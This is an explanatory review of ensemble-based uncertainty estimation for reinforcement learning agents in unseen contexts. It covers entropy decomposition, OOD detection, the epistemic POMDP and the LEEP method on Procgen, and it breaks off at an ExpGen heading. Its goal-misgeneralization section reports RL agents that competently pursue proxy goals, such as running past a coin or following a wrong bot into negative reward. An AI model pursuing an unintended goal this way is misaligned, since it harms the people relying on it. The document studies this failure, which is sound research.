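# Ensembles and uncertainty estimates for reinforcement learning agents in unseen contexts

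## Unseen contexts, epistemic uncertainty and ensembles

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much of the field's research has tested agents in the same environment they were trained in. An agent that plays a game well on the levels it practised may play badly on new ones, and such tests would miss this. A driving system faces the same problem when it learns in some cities and has to cope with others.

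One response is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same task, each with different starting weights or data, and then combine or compare their outputs. If the networks disagree on an unfamiliar input, their shared training probably did not determine what to do there, whereas agreement suggests that it did. Engineers use this signal to choose actions, steer exploration, raise alarms and decide when an agent should ask for help. How far they can trust it depends on what an ensemble measures.

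### Policies, values and contexts

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to every action in every state. The return is the total reward of an episode (one run from start to finish), usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that shrinks later rewards:

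r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

A value function predicts return. The version that matters most here, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action, or its Q-value, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent with the correct Q-values for every state would only have to pick the action with the highest one.

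The contextual MDP adds a way to distinguish one level of a game from another. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) splits the state into a context, which stays constant throughout an episode, and a sub-state, which may change from step to step. In a maze game, the context is the layout of the walls and the location of the prize, and the sub-state is the agent's position. The context may affect the rewards, the transitions, the starting position or only how the environment looks. Kirk and colleagues give a medical example in which each patient is a context, since patients react differently to the same treatment.

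In zero-shot transfer, the agent trains in one set of contexts and is scored by its expected return in another set, with no further training there. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, require that the two sets have no contexts in common. Researchers often also report the generalisation gap, which is training return minus test return. This gap can mislead because it is about zero for a policy that acts at random, so Kirk and colleagues want test return to take priority.

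An agent trained in a limited number of contexts also cannot tell which of the environments consistent with its training it is in. Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as an "epistemic POMDP", a decision problem with hidden information.

### Procgen, PPO and DQN

Most experiments on this subject need a large supply of levels, and many use Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level from a number, the seed, which fixes the layout, the artwork and the starting positions. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. In the usual test, on the easy setting, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels drawn from the full range. That range includes the training levels, but it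 is so large that nearly every test level is new. The hard setting allows 500 training levels and 200 million steps.

The usual Procgen test trains agents on only 200 levels. On the hard setting, Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to the small sets in almost all games. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. The researchers also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An uncertainty estimate ought to be useful when experience is this scarce.

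Two training algorithms come up repeatedly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the default in Procgen, adjusts a policy network directly. It makes actions more likely when they turned out better than expected, and it limits how much one update can change the policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead learns to predict Q by reducing the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and it takes the action with the highest predicted Q.

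The choice of algorithm affects which outputs can differ between ensemble members. Each PPO agent outputs a probability distribution over actions, while each DQN agent estimates the expected return of each action.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with unlimited data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The result of a fair coin toss is uncertain only in the first sense. If the coin's bias is unknown, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which a thousand tosses would remove. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), who present *probly*, a software package for estimating uncertainty, draw the same distinction and note that even a learner that knew the true probabilities could not predict the outcome with certainty.

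The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters in practice for agents. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) advise against exploring a region merely because it is noisy, since a faulty sensor will stay faulty, whereas a state the agent has never visited may be worth exploring. Transitions are deterministic in all 16 Procgen games, so an agent's prediction errors in a held-out level come mostly from missing experience rather than chance.

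A single network's output does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Suppose a policy network puts 50% on "left" and 50% on "right" at some junction. It may do so because both corridors lead to the prize equally well, or because its training included nothing like this junction. Ensembles are meant to separate the two cases. In the definition that Weltevrede and colleagues use, an ensemble averages the outputs of networks that have randomly drawn starting weights and are all trained on the same data. Where the data determine the answer, every member should reproduce it. Elsewhere, each member's answer depends partly on its starting weights, so the answers can differ.

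### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The standard way to turn this into a number uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. With two actions it runs from 0, when one action has all the probability, to 1, when the odds are even. For an ensemble the following holds exactly:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

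The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the remaining term, the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member, is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In practice, one computes this term by subtracting the average entropy from the total uncertainty, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains for an ensemble of any size.

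If four members of a five-member ensemble put all their probability on "left" and the fifth puts all of it on "right", the averaged prediction is 80% left and 20% right, with an entropy of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. Each member's own prediction has zero entropy, so the average member entropy is zero and all 0.72 bits come from disagreement. If every member instead assigns 50% to each action, the average is also 50/50 and the total entropy rises to 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is then also 1 bit, so none of the total comes from disagreement.

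| Five members, two actions | Averaged prediction | Total (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, but split 4 to 1 | 80/20 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| All at 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All at 80/20 | 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

Total entropy is higher for the unanimous 50/50 ensemble than for the divided one, so an alarm based on it would give a higher reading for the unanimous ensemble. The divided ensemble also has the same average prediction as five members that all predict 80/20, so keeping only the average discards the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

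When an ensemble predicts values instead of probabilities, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Charpentier and colleagues use a DQN ensemble in which each member predicts a mean and a spread for the return of each action. The average of the spreads estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means across members estimates epistemic uncertainty.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to apply to policies than to classifiers. In a classifier, aleatoric uncertainty refers to the true distribution of labels for an image, but a state has no true distribution of actions. When every member of a PPO ensemble assigns 50% probability to each of two actions, the cause may be two equally good routes or a training procedure that rewards some randomness, and neither is noise in the environment. Disagreement between members is easier to interpret,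 though its interpretation is also open to dispute.

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, illustrate the dispute with two learners who are predicting a coin toss. One considers every degree of bias equally likely. The other is sure that the coin always lands the same way but does not know which way. The dispute is over which learner should have the greatest epistemic uncertainty. The entropy formula gives the second learner the full 1 bit, and the first, who knows nothing about the bias, about 0.28 bits. So the formula measures conflict between firm opinions, which is not quite the same as ignorance, and an ensemble whose members are all vague about a strange input will get a low epistemic score for it.

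*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out that the approach also assumes the candidate models will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary training enforces the agreement but does nothing to enforce the disagreement, so five networks with the same architecture and the same data may well extrapolate in the same direction.

### Measuring how well a score separates old from new

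Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input or episode comes from a different source than the training data. A detector computes a score for each input, such as ensemble disagreement, and flags the input if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate, which is the share of OOD inputs the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds.

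The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen new input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if two familiar levels score 0.1 and 0.3 and two new ones score 0.2 and 0.7, the new level scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

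A detector with a good AUROC can still be a poor alarm. If one episode in a hundred is new, a detector that catches 90% of the new ones at a false positive rate of 10% will raise about eleven false alarms for every true one. The user must also still choose a threshold, and AUROC does not measure whether the agent would have done well or badly in the flagged episodes.

### Losing competence and losing the goal

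An agent in an unseen context may get stuck or wander, or it may keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an agent that had always found its coin at the end of the level ran past the coin to the end when the coin was elsewhere. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent earns low reward in a new environment but still acts capably, as if it were optimizing some other reward. Their formal test requires that the agent's behaviour be better explained as the pursuit of a goal than as the output of an unoptimized policy.

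Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, they would count the case as a failure of capability. One of their example agents showed both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near one spot. When they left the view alone but replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

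A proxy goal is an unintended goal that earned the same reward as the intended goal in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) sort levels by whether training on them can expose a proxy goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes optimal pursuit of the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended goal.

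They then prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops within 0.01 of the best achievable return. A policy that pursues the proxy on every level can meet this stopping criterion. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a companion result for the case where two objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training: a training method that is indifferent between capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong objective. Both theorems show that such failures are possible, but not how probable they are.

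### Three questions behind one score

When disagreement or entropy is high, the situation may be "unfamiliar" in at least three different senses: the input may be new, the agent may lack a good idea of what to do, or training may not have settled what the objective is in that situation.

Even in ordinary image classifiers, uncertainty about the label is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with full confidence if it has the features that separate cats from dogs. They tested 14 image models with scores based on label uncertainty. A threshold that correctly classed 95% of the familiar images as familiar also classed more than 60% of the new ones as familiar, on average. Some familiar images were also mistaken for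 new ones, because photographs with several objects in them had high uncertainty.

They argue that ensembles do not close the gap, because with unlimited training data epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero but new kinds of input would still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, detection of new inputs got worse as the training data grew. This is a sound objection in principle to using ensemble disagreement as a test of novelty, but disagreement can still be of some use in practice. In the benchmark that Hofman and colleagues ran on images very unlike the training set, an ensemble clearly beat a single network.

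Novelty is often not a problem for an agent. Every held-out Procgen level is new, but an agent that has learned the game properly should play it without hesitation. A low uncertainty score would then correctly indicate that the agent can cope, but would fail to indicate that the level is new. Charpentier and colleagues combine the two criteria when they ask that an agent flag anomalous states "when it does not know what action to take".

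The support of a learned objective is the set of situations in which the training data determine which actions the objective requires. Outside the support, objectives that fit the data equally well can require different actions, yet an agent may pursue one of them with complete confidence.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that an agent can mostly know how to act on a new input even when its training left the objective ambiguous. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Neither object had appeared in training. The agent still found its way through the maze, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 counted runs. Its training had not determined which object it should pursue, because "go to the yellow thing" and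 "go to the line" had earned identical reward in every training level.

Langosco and colleagues did not measure ensemble disagreement in these mazes, so the following cases are hypothetical. If all five members of an ensemble followed colour, their disagreement would be zero at every junction, even though training had left the goal open. If four followed colour and one followed shape, disagreement would be 0.72 bits at a junction where the gem lay left and the line lay right. It would also be 0.72 bits if all five shared one goal but split four to one over which corridor led to it.

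Experiments by Wimmer and colleagues suggest that ensemble members sometimes all agree and sometimes conflict on unfamiliar inputs. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups. In some versions, they added a clue that also revealed the group, either a colour for the whole image or a single coloured pixel. They tested every version on zeros, a digit absent from training, so that the input was always equally new. After training with a strong colour clue, the members contradicted one another with near-total confidence on most zeros. Without any clue, they fully disagreed on only a few zeros. When the single pixel revealed the group in every training image, the members tended to conflict at first but began to agree again as training continued.

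## LEEP: linked policies trained on resampled levels

An agent has to act in a new level whether or not the members of its ensemble agree. Ghosh and colleagues asked how an agent should best act when its training has left it unsure how the new level works. They built an ensemble method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), to approximate the answer. Their starting point is that the best strategy for the training levels can be a poor one for new levels, even when both sets come from the same source.

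Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure unambiguously. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to use the map. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would be better, even though it was the worse choice in every training zoo.

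The robot has all the information it needs because the map shows where the otters are, but it is unsure how to read the map. This epistemic uncertainty has the same effect as hiding part of the zoo.

### An agent that repeats its mistakes

Ghosh and colleagues reproduced the problem in a game that differs from ordinary image classification by allowing more than one guess per picture. In each episode, the agent guesses the category of one picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. A correct guess scores 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess scores −1, and the agent must guess again about the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

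Rahme (2022), one of the paper's two lead authors, gives the details in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*. The agent, a DQN, trained on 10,000 pictures and was then tested on new ones. To rule out poor exploration as an explanation, the researchers filled its store of past experience in advance with every possible guess for every training picture.

The trained agent saw the same picture each time and had no memory of its earlier guesses, so it repeated a wrong first guess 19 more times. If such an agent mislabels one new picture in ten, it loses an average of 2 points per picture.

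The researchers compared the plain DQN with two variants. One guessed at random after a wrong first answer. The other tried the categories from most to least probable, as estimated by a classifier trained on the same pictures. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both variants beat the plain DQN on new ones.

Training did not reward either habit. Once the DQN classified every training image correctly on the first attempt, its output on a second attempt had no effect on its score. All methods that treat the task as an MDP have the same problem, because every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar failure in mazes, where an agent that walks into a wall sees the same image as before and walks into it again.

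### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues construct one from the agent's uncertainty. They start with a prior P(M), which gives a probability to each environment M that the agent might be in. Training provides evidence D about the dynamics and rewards of the training contexts. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior P(M | D) over the environments that are consistent with this evidence. These candidate environments are identical on the training levels but can differ on all the others. In the clothing game, each candidate is a labelling rule that fits the 10,000 training pictures, and two of these rules may label a new picture differently.

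An episode of the epistemic POMDP starts by drawing one candidate M at random from the posterior. The agent then acts in M until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent sees only s. This still includes the context. In the clothing game, for example, the player can see the whole picture but does not know how the game will respond to each answer.

Proposition 5.1 in the paper connects this construction to performance in new levels. If the true environment is itself a random draw from the prior, then for any policy π

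return of π in the epistemic POMDP = E[ J(π, M) | D ]

where J(π, M) is the expected return of π in environment M. The right side is the return to expect at test time, given what happened in training. A policy that maximizes it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected test return on the same prior and evidence.

The proof takes only a few lines because both sides average over the same posterior. The condition on the prior is harder to meet. Nobody knows the right prior for a video game that the agent sees as pixels, so the proposition defines a target without giving a way to reach it. A policy that is best on average over the wrong candidates may do badly in the real environment.

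Candidates can differ in their rewards as well as their transitions. In the maze experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, for example, one candidate would reward reaching yellow objects and another would reward reaching lines. Both fit the training mazes, so a Bayes-optimal agent would have to allow for both if its prior included them.

An agent can also learn during the episode which candidates to rule out. If "t-shirt" is wrong, "coat" becomes more probable. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore generally needs memory. Much of the earlier work on Bayesian reinforcement learning let the agent keep learning on one task, where thorough exploration eventually improves its return. Here only a single test episode counts, so exploration is useful only if it improves the return within that episode.

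### A worked example with two labels

Suppose the posterior for a new picture is 64% t-shirt and 36% coat. An agent that always says "t-shirt" makes no errors if that is right and 20 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 errors. An agent that works by elimination says "t-shirt" first and then, if that is wrong, "coat". It makes one error 36% of the time, so it averages 0.36 errors.

A memoryless agent cannot eliminate anything, but it can guess at random. If it gives the correct label with probability q at each attempt, it makes 1/q − 1 errors on average before it succeeds. So an agent that says "t-shirt" with probability q and "coat" otherwise should expect

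0.64/q + 0.36/(1 − q) − 1

errors. Rahme derives the general solution, which is to guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. The square roots here are 0.8 and 0.6, so the best memoryless agent says "t-shirt" 4/7 of the time and "coat" 3/7 of the time, and makes 0.96 errors on average.

| Policy | Errors if it is a t-shirt | Errors if it is a coat | Expected errors |
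|---|---|---|---|
| Always "t-shirt" | 0 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Fair coin at each guess | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "T-shirt" with probability 4/7 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| Elimination | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |

The 20-guess limit hardly affects the random policies, but without it the agent that always guesses "t-shirt" would have infinite expected errors. Guessing each label at its posterior probability, 64% and 36%, gives 1 expected error, the same as a fair coin. The best memoryless agent makes only 0.04 fewer expected errors than the coin, and adding memory removes another 0.6.

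### When the candidates' best policies mislead

A policy that is optimal in nearly all the candidates might seem a safe choice. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it can do worse than random action, using a construction that is easy to fill in with numbers. An agent can either stay, which always earns 0, or switch. In environment A, which has a posterior probability of 99%, switching earns 1. In environment B, which has the remaining 1%, switching costs 199. "Always switch" is optimal in A, so it has a 99% chance of being the optimal policy. Its average reward per step is nevertheless

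0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1

An agent that tosses a coin between the two actions loses only 0.5 per step, and one that always stays loses nothing.

An ensemble's agreement doesn't show that an action is safe. If 100 policies were each optimal in their own candidate, with 99 candidates like A and one like B, they would vote 99 to 1 for switching, and their disagreement would be only 0.08 bits. The vote reflects how likely the majority is to be wrong, but not how bad an error would be.

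The best action may also not be optimal in any of the candidate environments. Suppose that A and B are equally probable and that there are two ways to switch. "Switch 1" gives a reward of 1 in A and −2 in B, and "switch 2" does the reverse. Each is the best action in one environment, but each loses 0.5 per step on average. Staying earns 0 in both, so it is the best memoryless policy even though it is not the best action in either environment. Two policies trained separately in A and B would never choose to stay, so no rule for choosing between their actions could find this policy.

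The result depends on the agent having no memory. An agent that could see and remember its rewards would try "switch 1" once, losing an average of 0.5 in reward, and then earn 1 on every later step by repeating the action that works.

The best memoryless policy is often random, but encouraging randomness in general may not produce it. PPO agents are usually trained with an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over several actions. In certain goal-reaching problems, the bonus does produce the Bayes-optimal memoryless policy, but only for one particular posterior. Ghosh and colleagues use a branching path to show how the bonus can fail. The agent goes left or right at each of n forks. The goal is at the far left in one candidate and at the far right in the other, and the two are equally probable. A wrong ending sends the agent back to the start.

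The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it, so it reaches the goal on half of its attempts. With ten forks, an agent that chooses at random everywhere succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that picks a side at the first fork and follows it with 90% reliability at each of the other nine succeeds about 19% of the time, and with 50 forks its success rate falls to about 0.3%. A fully deterministic agent reaches the goal in one candidate and never in the other. Randomness lowers the success rate at every fork except the first, where it helps because the agent does not know which way to go.

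### From several candidates to one policy

Averaging over every environment consistent with 200 levels of a video game is impossible, so Ghosh and colleagues draw n candidates M₁, …, Mₙ from an approximate posterior and look for the policy with the highest average return across them. They train one policy πᵢ in each candidate, which lets them use ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, and combine these policies into a single policy π.

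To compare policies they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q). It is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and it becomes large when p often picks actions that q rarely picks. Proposition 6.1 gives a lower bound on the average return of the combined policy:

average return of π ≥ (1/n) Σ J(πᵢ, Mᵢ) − c · Σ E[ √KL(πᵢ ‖ π) ]

with c = √2 · r_max / ((1 − γ)² n)

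Here r_max is the largest absolute reward in any candidate, and the expectation runs over the states that πᵢ visits in Mᵢ.

The proof compares π with πᵢ in each candidate. A standard lemma expresses the difference in their returns as a sum over the states that πᵢ visits, where each term measures how much better the actions of πᵢ are than those of π. No action's value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ), so each term is small when the two policies mostly choose the same actions. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the difference in action probabilities in terms of the square root of the KL divergence.

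If the individual policies all earn high returns and one policy can imitate them closely, that policy will also earn a high return on average. If no single policy can imitate them, their high returns don't guarantee a high return for any single policy. For example, the two policies that switch in different ways each do perfectly in their own environment, but any mixture of them loses 0.5 per step.

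Proposition 6.2 turns the bound into a training objective. Let f be a link function, a rule that combines n policies into one and gives back π when all n of them are π. Train the policies to maximize

(1/n) Σ J(πᵢ, Mᵢ) − α · Σ E[ √KL(πᵢ ‖ f(π₁, …, πₙ)) ]

If the weight α is at least c, the combined policy at the objective's maximum is optimal across the n candidates. If all n policies were copies of the best single policy, their disagreement penalty would be zero and the objective would equal that policy's average return. The maximum of the objective must therefore be at least as high. By Proposition 6.1, the combined policy earns at least the value of the objective, so at the maximum it earns at least as much as the best single policy.

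Both propositions are about memoryless policies. In the two-label example, even a perfect solution to this objective would average 0.96 errors, compared with 0.36 for an agent that can rule out a label after it proves wrong.

### Resampled levels and the maximum link

LEEP gets its candidates by bootstrap sampling. For each ensemble member, it draws levels at random from the training set with replacement, so some levels come up more than once and others are missing. With 200 draws from 200 levels, each member would get about 127 different levels, and any two members would share about 80.

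The link function takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action, then rescales these maximums to add up to 1. If three members give "left" a probability of 1 and the fourth gives "right" a probability of 1, both actions have a maximum of 1 and the linked policy is 50/50. A plain average would be 75/25. If all four members give 80% to "left" and 20% to "right", the linked policy does too. Ghosh and colleagues chose the maximum so that the linked policy would not dismiss an action to which at least one member gives substantial probability. The link function still cannot recover an action to which every member gives little or no probability, such as "stay" in the example with two ways to switch, so the penalty would have to do that during training.

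Each member plays levels from its own sample and then updates its network to reduce

PPO loss + α · E[ KL(πᵢ ‖ linked policy) ]

After training, the agent plays new levels with the linked policy.

The penalty should make it harder to memorize individual levels. If a member has learned the route through one level by recognizing a detail of its artwork, members that never trained on that level will probably favor other actions there. The linked policy will then spread its probability over several actions, and the member will incur a penalty for its certainty. A behavior that works across many levels should incur a smaller penalty, because the other members are likely to have learned it too.

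*Distral* (2017), a method for learning several tasks at once, has a similar structure to LEEP. Each task has its own policy, and a KL penalty pulls these policies towards a shared one that captures their common behaviour. What the agent learns in one task can then help it in the others. Distral trains its shared policy as an extra policy, whereas LEEP computes its linked policy directly from the ensemble members.

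More importantly, each Distral policy trains on a single task, which in a game could mean a single level, while each LEEP policy trains on a large sample of levels that overlaps with the other policies' samples. Each sample therefore represents a version of the whole game. Distral is meant to make the training tasks easier to solve, while LEEP is meant to keep the policies from fitting individual levels too closely. When Ghosh and colleagues ran both on Maze, a Procgen game in which the agent has to find its way to a goal, Distral sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve performance on new levels as LEEP did.

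### How far practice departs from the theorem

Proposition 6.2 needs a minimum penalty weight, and the experiments used far less. LEEP takes its discount factor from the PPO settings in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), a method for choosing which training levels to practise. The value there is 0.999, the same as in the original Procgen experiments of Cobbe and colleagues. With four members, the theorem requires

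α ≥ √2 · r_max / ((1 − 0.999)² × 4) ≈ 353,553 · r_max

The experiments used a weight of 1, which Rahme reports came from a search over 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on Maze.

Part of this difference arises because the theorem weighs the penalty against the return of a whole episode, whereas PPO uses the advantage of individual actions. Converting the requirement to PPO's scale lowers it to about 1,414 · r_max. The code also rescales returns, so r_max would not be the raw game score. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Ghosh and colleagues did not try to make their bound as tight as possible. Even so, a weight of 1 is far outside the range that the theorem covers.

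A weight that small would fail in the example with two ways to switch. At a discount of 0.999, two members that each take their preferred switch score 1,000 on the theorem's objective, minus about 1.7 times the weight. Two members that both stay score 0. With a weight of 1, the pair that switches therefore scores higher, at about 998, even though the linked policy would lose 0.5 per step. Staying scores higher than this pair only when the weight exceeds about 600.

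LEEP also penalizes the KL divergence itself instead of its square root, so it penalizes small disagreements less than the theorem does. When the divergence is 0.01, for example, the penalty is a tenth as large. Rahme mentions that the update considers disagreement only at the current step and ignores how an action might lead to states where the members disagree more or less. This simplification is common and tends to make training work better, but it means that the algorithm does not exactly solve the problem in the theorem.

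The most important gap lies in the candidates, and a larger weight would not close it. All of the candidates consist of real training levels, and a level works the same way in every sample that contains it. Since the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy could play every training level perfectly and so be optimal in all four candidates. Four copies of that policy would maximize the theorem's objective, with no disagreement to penalize. Plain PPO also optimizes for that policy. The conflicts that make the epistemic POMDP interesting are about levels outside the training set, and resampling the training levels does not add them to the candidates.

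So if LEEP does better than PPO on new levels, the theorem doesn't explain why. A more plausible explanation is that the members learn behavior that carries over to new levels because they train on different levels and are kept similar to one another. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP "only a crude approximation" of the ideal.

The same limitation applies to ambiguous goals. Resampling the training mazes would give the members no evidence to distinguish "go to the yellow thing" from "go to the line", but their random starting weights might still lead them to different goals.

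### Results on held-out levels

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four ensemble members on four Procgen games: Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball. They picked these games because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test performance in them. They used the usual easy setting and averaged results over five runs with different random seeds. The baseline was a PPO agent with an entropy bonus.

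LEEP's four members shared the experience budget of a single agent. In each training round, a member collected 4,096 steps, compared with 16,384 for the PPO agent, so that every network received the same number of updates. A run of 50 million steps took about five hours on four GPUs, and memory limits made larger ensembles impractical.

The published curves extend to about 50 million steps, twice the usual budget. Ghosh and colleagues conclude from them that LEEP clearly beats PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matches it on BigFish, with less variation between runs. Rahme gives the test returns at 25 million steps, including those of a PPO agent with an added memory:

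| Test return at 25 million steps | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 1.68 ± 0.33 |
| PPO with memory | 5.25 ± 0.5 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 2.74 ± 1.1 | 1.57 ± 0.3 |
| LEEP | 6.53 ± 0.12 | 3.73 ± 0.45 | 4.16 ± 0.42 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |

At the standard budget, LEEP improves on PPO by 28% on Maze and 31% on Heist. The difference on BigFish is small compared with the variation between runs. The two methods tie on Dodgeball, so the advantage that Ghosh and colleagues report there must have appeared later in training. The Maze result also benefits from the researchers having tuned the penalty weight on that game. Four games picked for their large gaps are a narrow test. In a later comparison on all 16 games, *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports a lower test score for LEEP than for PPO in 13.

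LEEP's returns on the training levels were equal to or higher than PPO's in all four games, and its generalisation gap was smaller. The difference was most pronounced in Maze with the training set reduced to 50 levels. PPO's return on new mazes, unlike LEEP's, fell during training and ended below that of its random initial policy.

Bayes-optimal behaviour generally requires memory, so adding memory to PPO might be enough. To test this, Rahme trained an extra network to identify the current training level from the episode so far, and gave the policy access to its output. The network identified the right level more than 99% of the time, but the agent with memory did no better on new levels than plain PPO. In training, the agent could already see everything relevant about the level, so it had nothing to gain from remembering what had happened. For a similar reason, the DQN in the clothing game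 never learned to change its answer.

### Which parts of LEEP help

The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time. On Maze, an ensemble that trained without the penalty and played with a mixture of its members' policies did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Replacing the maximum link with a plain average also lowered the test return.

Test return on Maze also rose with ensemble size. When each member received the same number of updates, it was 5.11 with one member, 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight. Rahme considers four a reasonable compromise because each additional member has to collect its own experience.

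Rahme's results for different penalty weights, also after 25 million steps, show how differently the games respond:

| Penalty weight | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.78 | 3.3 | 1.57 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 5.73 | 3.4 | 2.35 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 5.94 | 3.2 | 2.85 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 6.54 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 3.15 | 1.21 | 1.64 |

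On Maze and Heist, LEEP beats PPO at every penalty weight, including 0. Training several members on resampled levels accounts for a little under half of the improvement on Maze, and the penalty accounts for the rest. On BigFish and Dodgeball, the ensemble without a penalty does much worse than PPO, and only a weight of 1 reaches PPO's score. This may be because each member gets only a quarter of the experience, which is not enough in those games unless the penalty lets members learn from one another.

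Rahme describes performance as roughly consistent for weights between 0.1 and 10. This is a fair description of Maze and Heist, but on Dodgeball the return more than doubles as the weight rises from 0.1 to 1. At a weight of 100, the returns on Maze, Heist and BigFish are lower than with no penalty, so moving towards the weights that the theorem requires made the results worse.

All these experiments measure return. They do not show whether the members disagreed more in the levels where the agent failed, and a user would need to know this before treating disagreement as a warning. LEEP's training reduces disagreement only in the states that its members visit in training levels. In a new level the members may still conflict. The maximum link then makes the agent's next action more random, and the agent has no other response.

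## ExpGen: exploring when the ensemble disagrees

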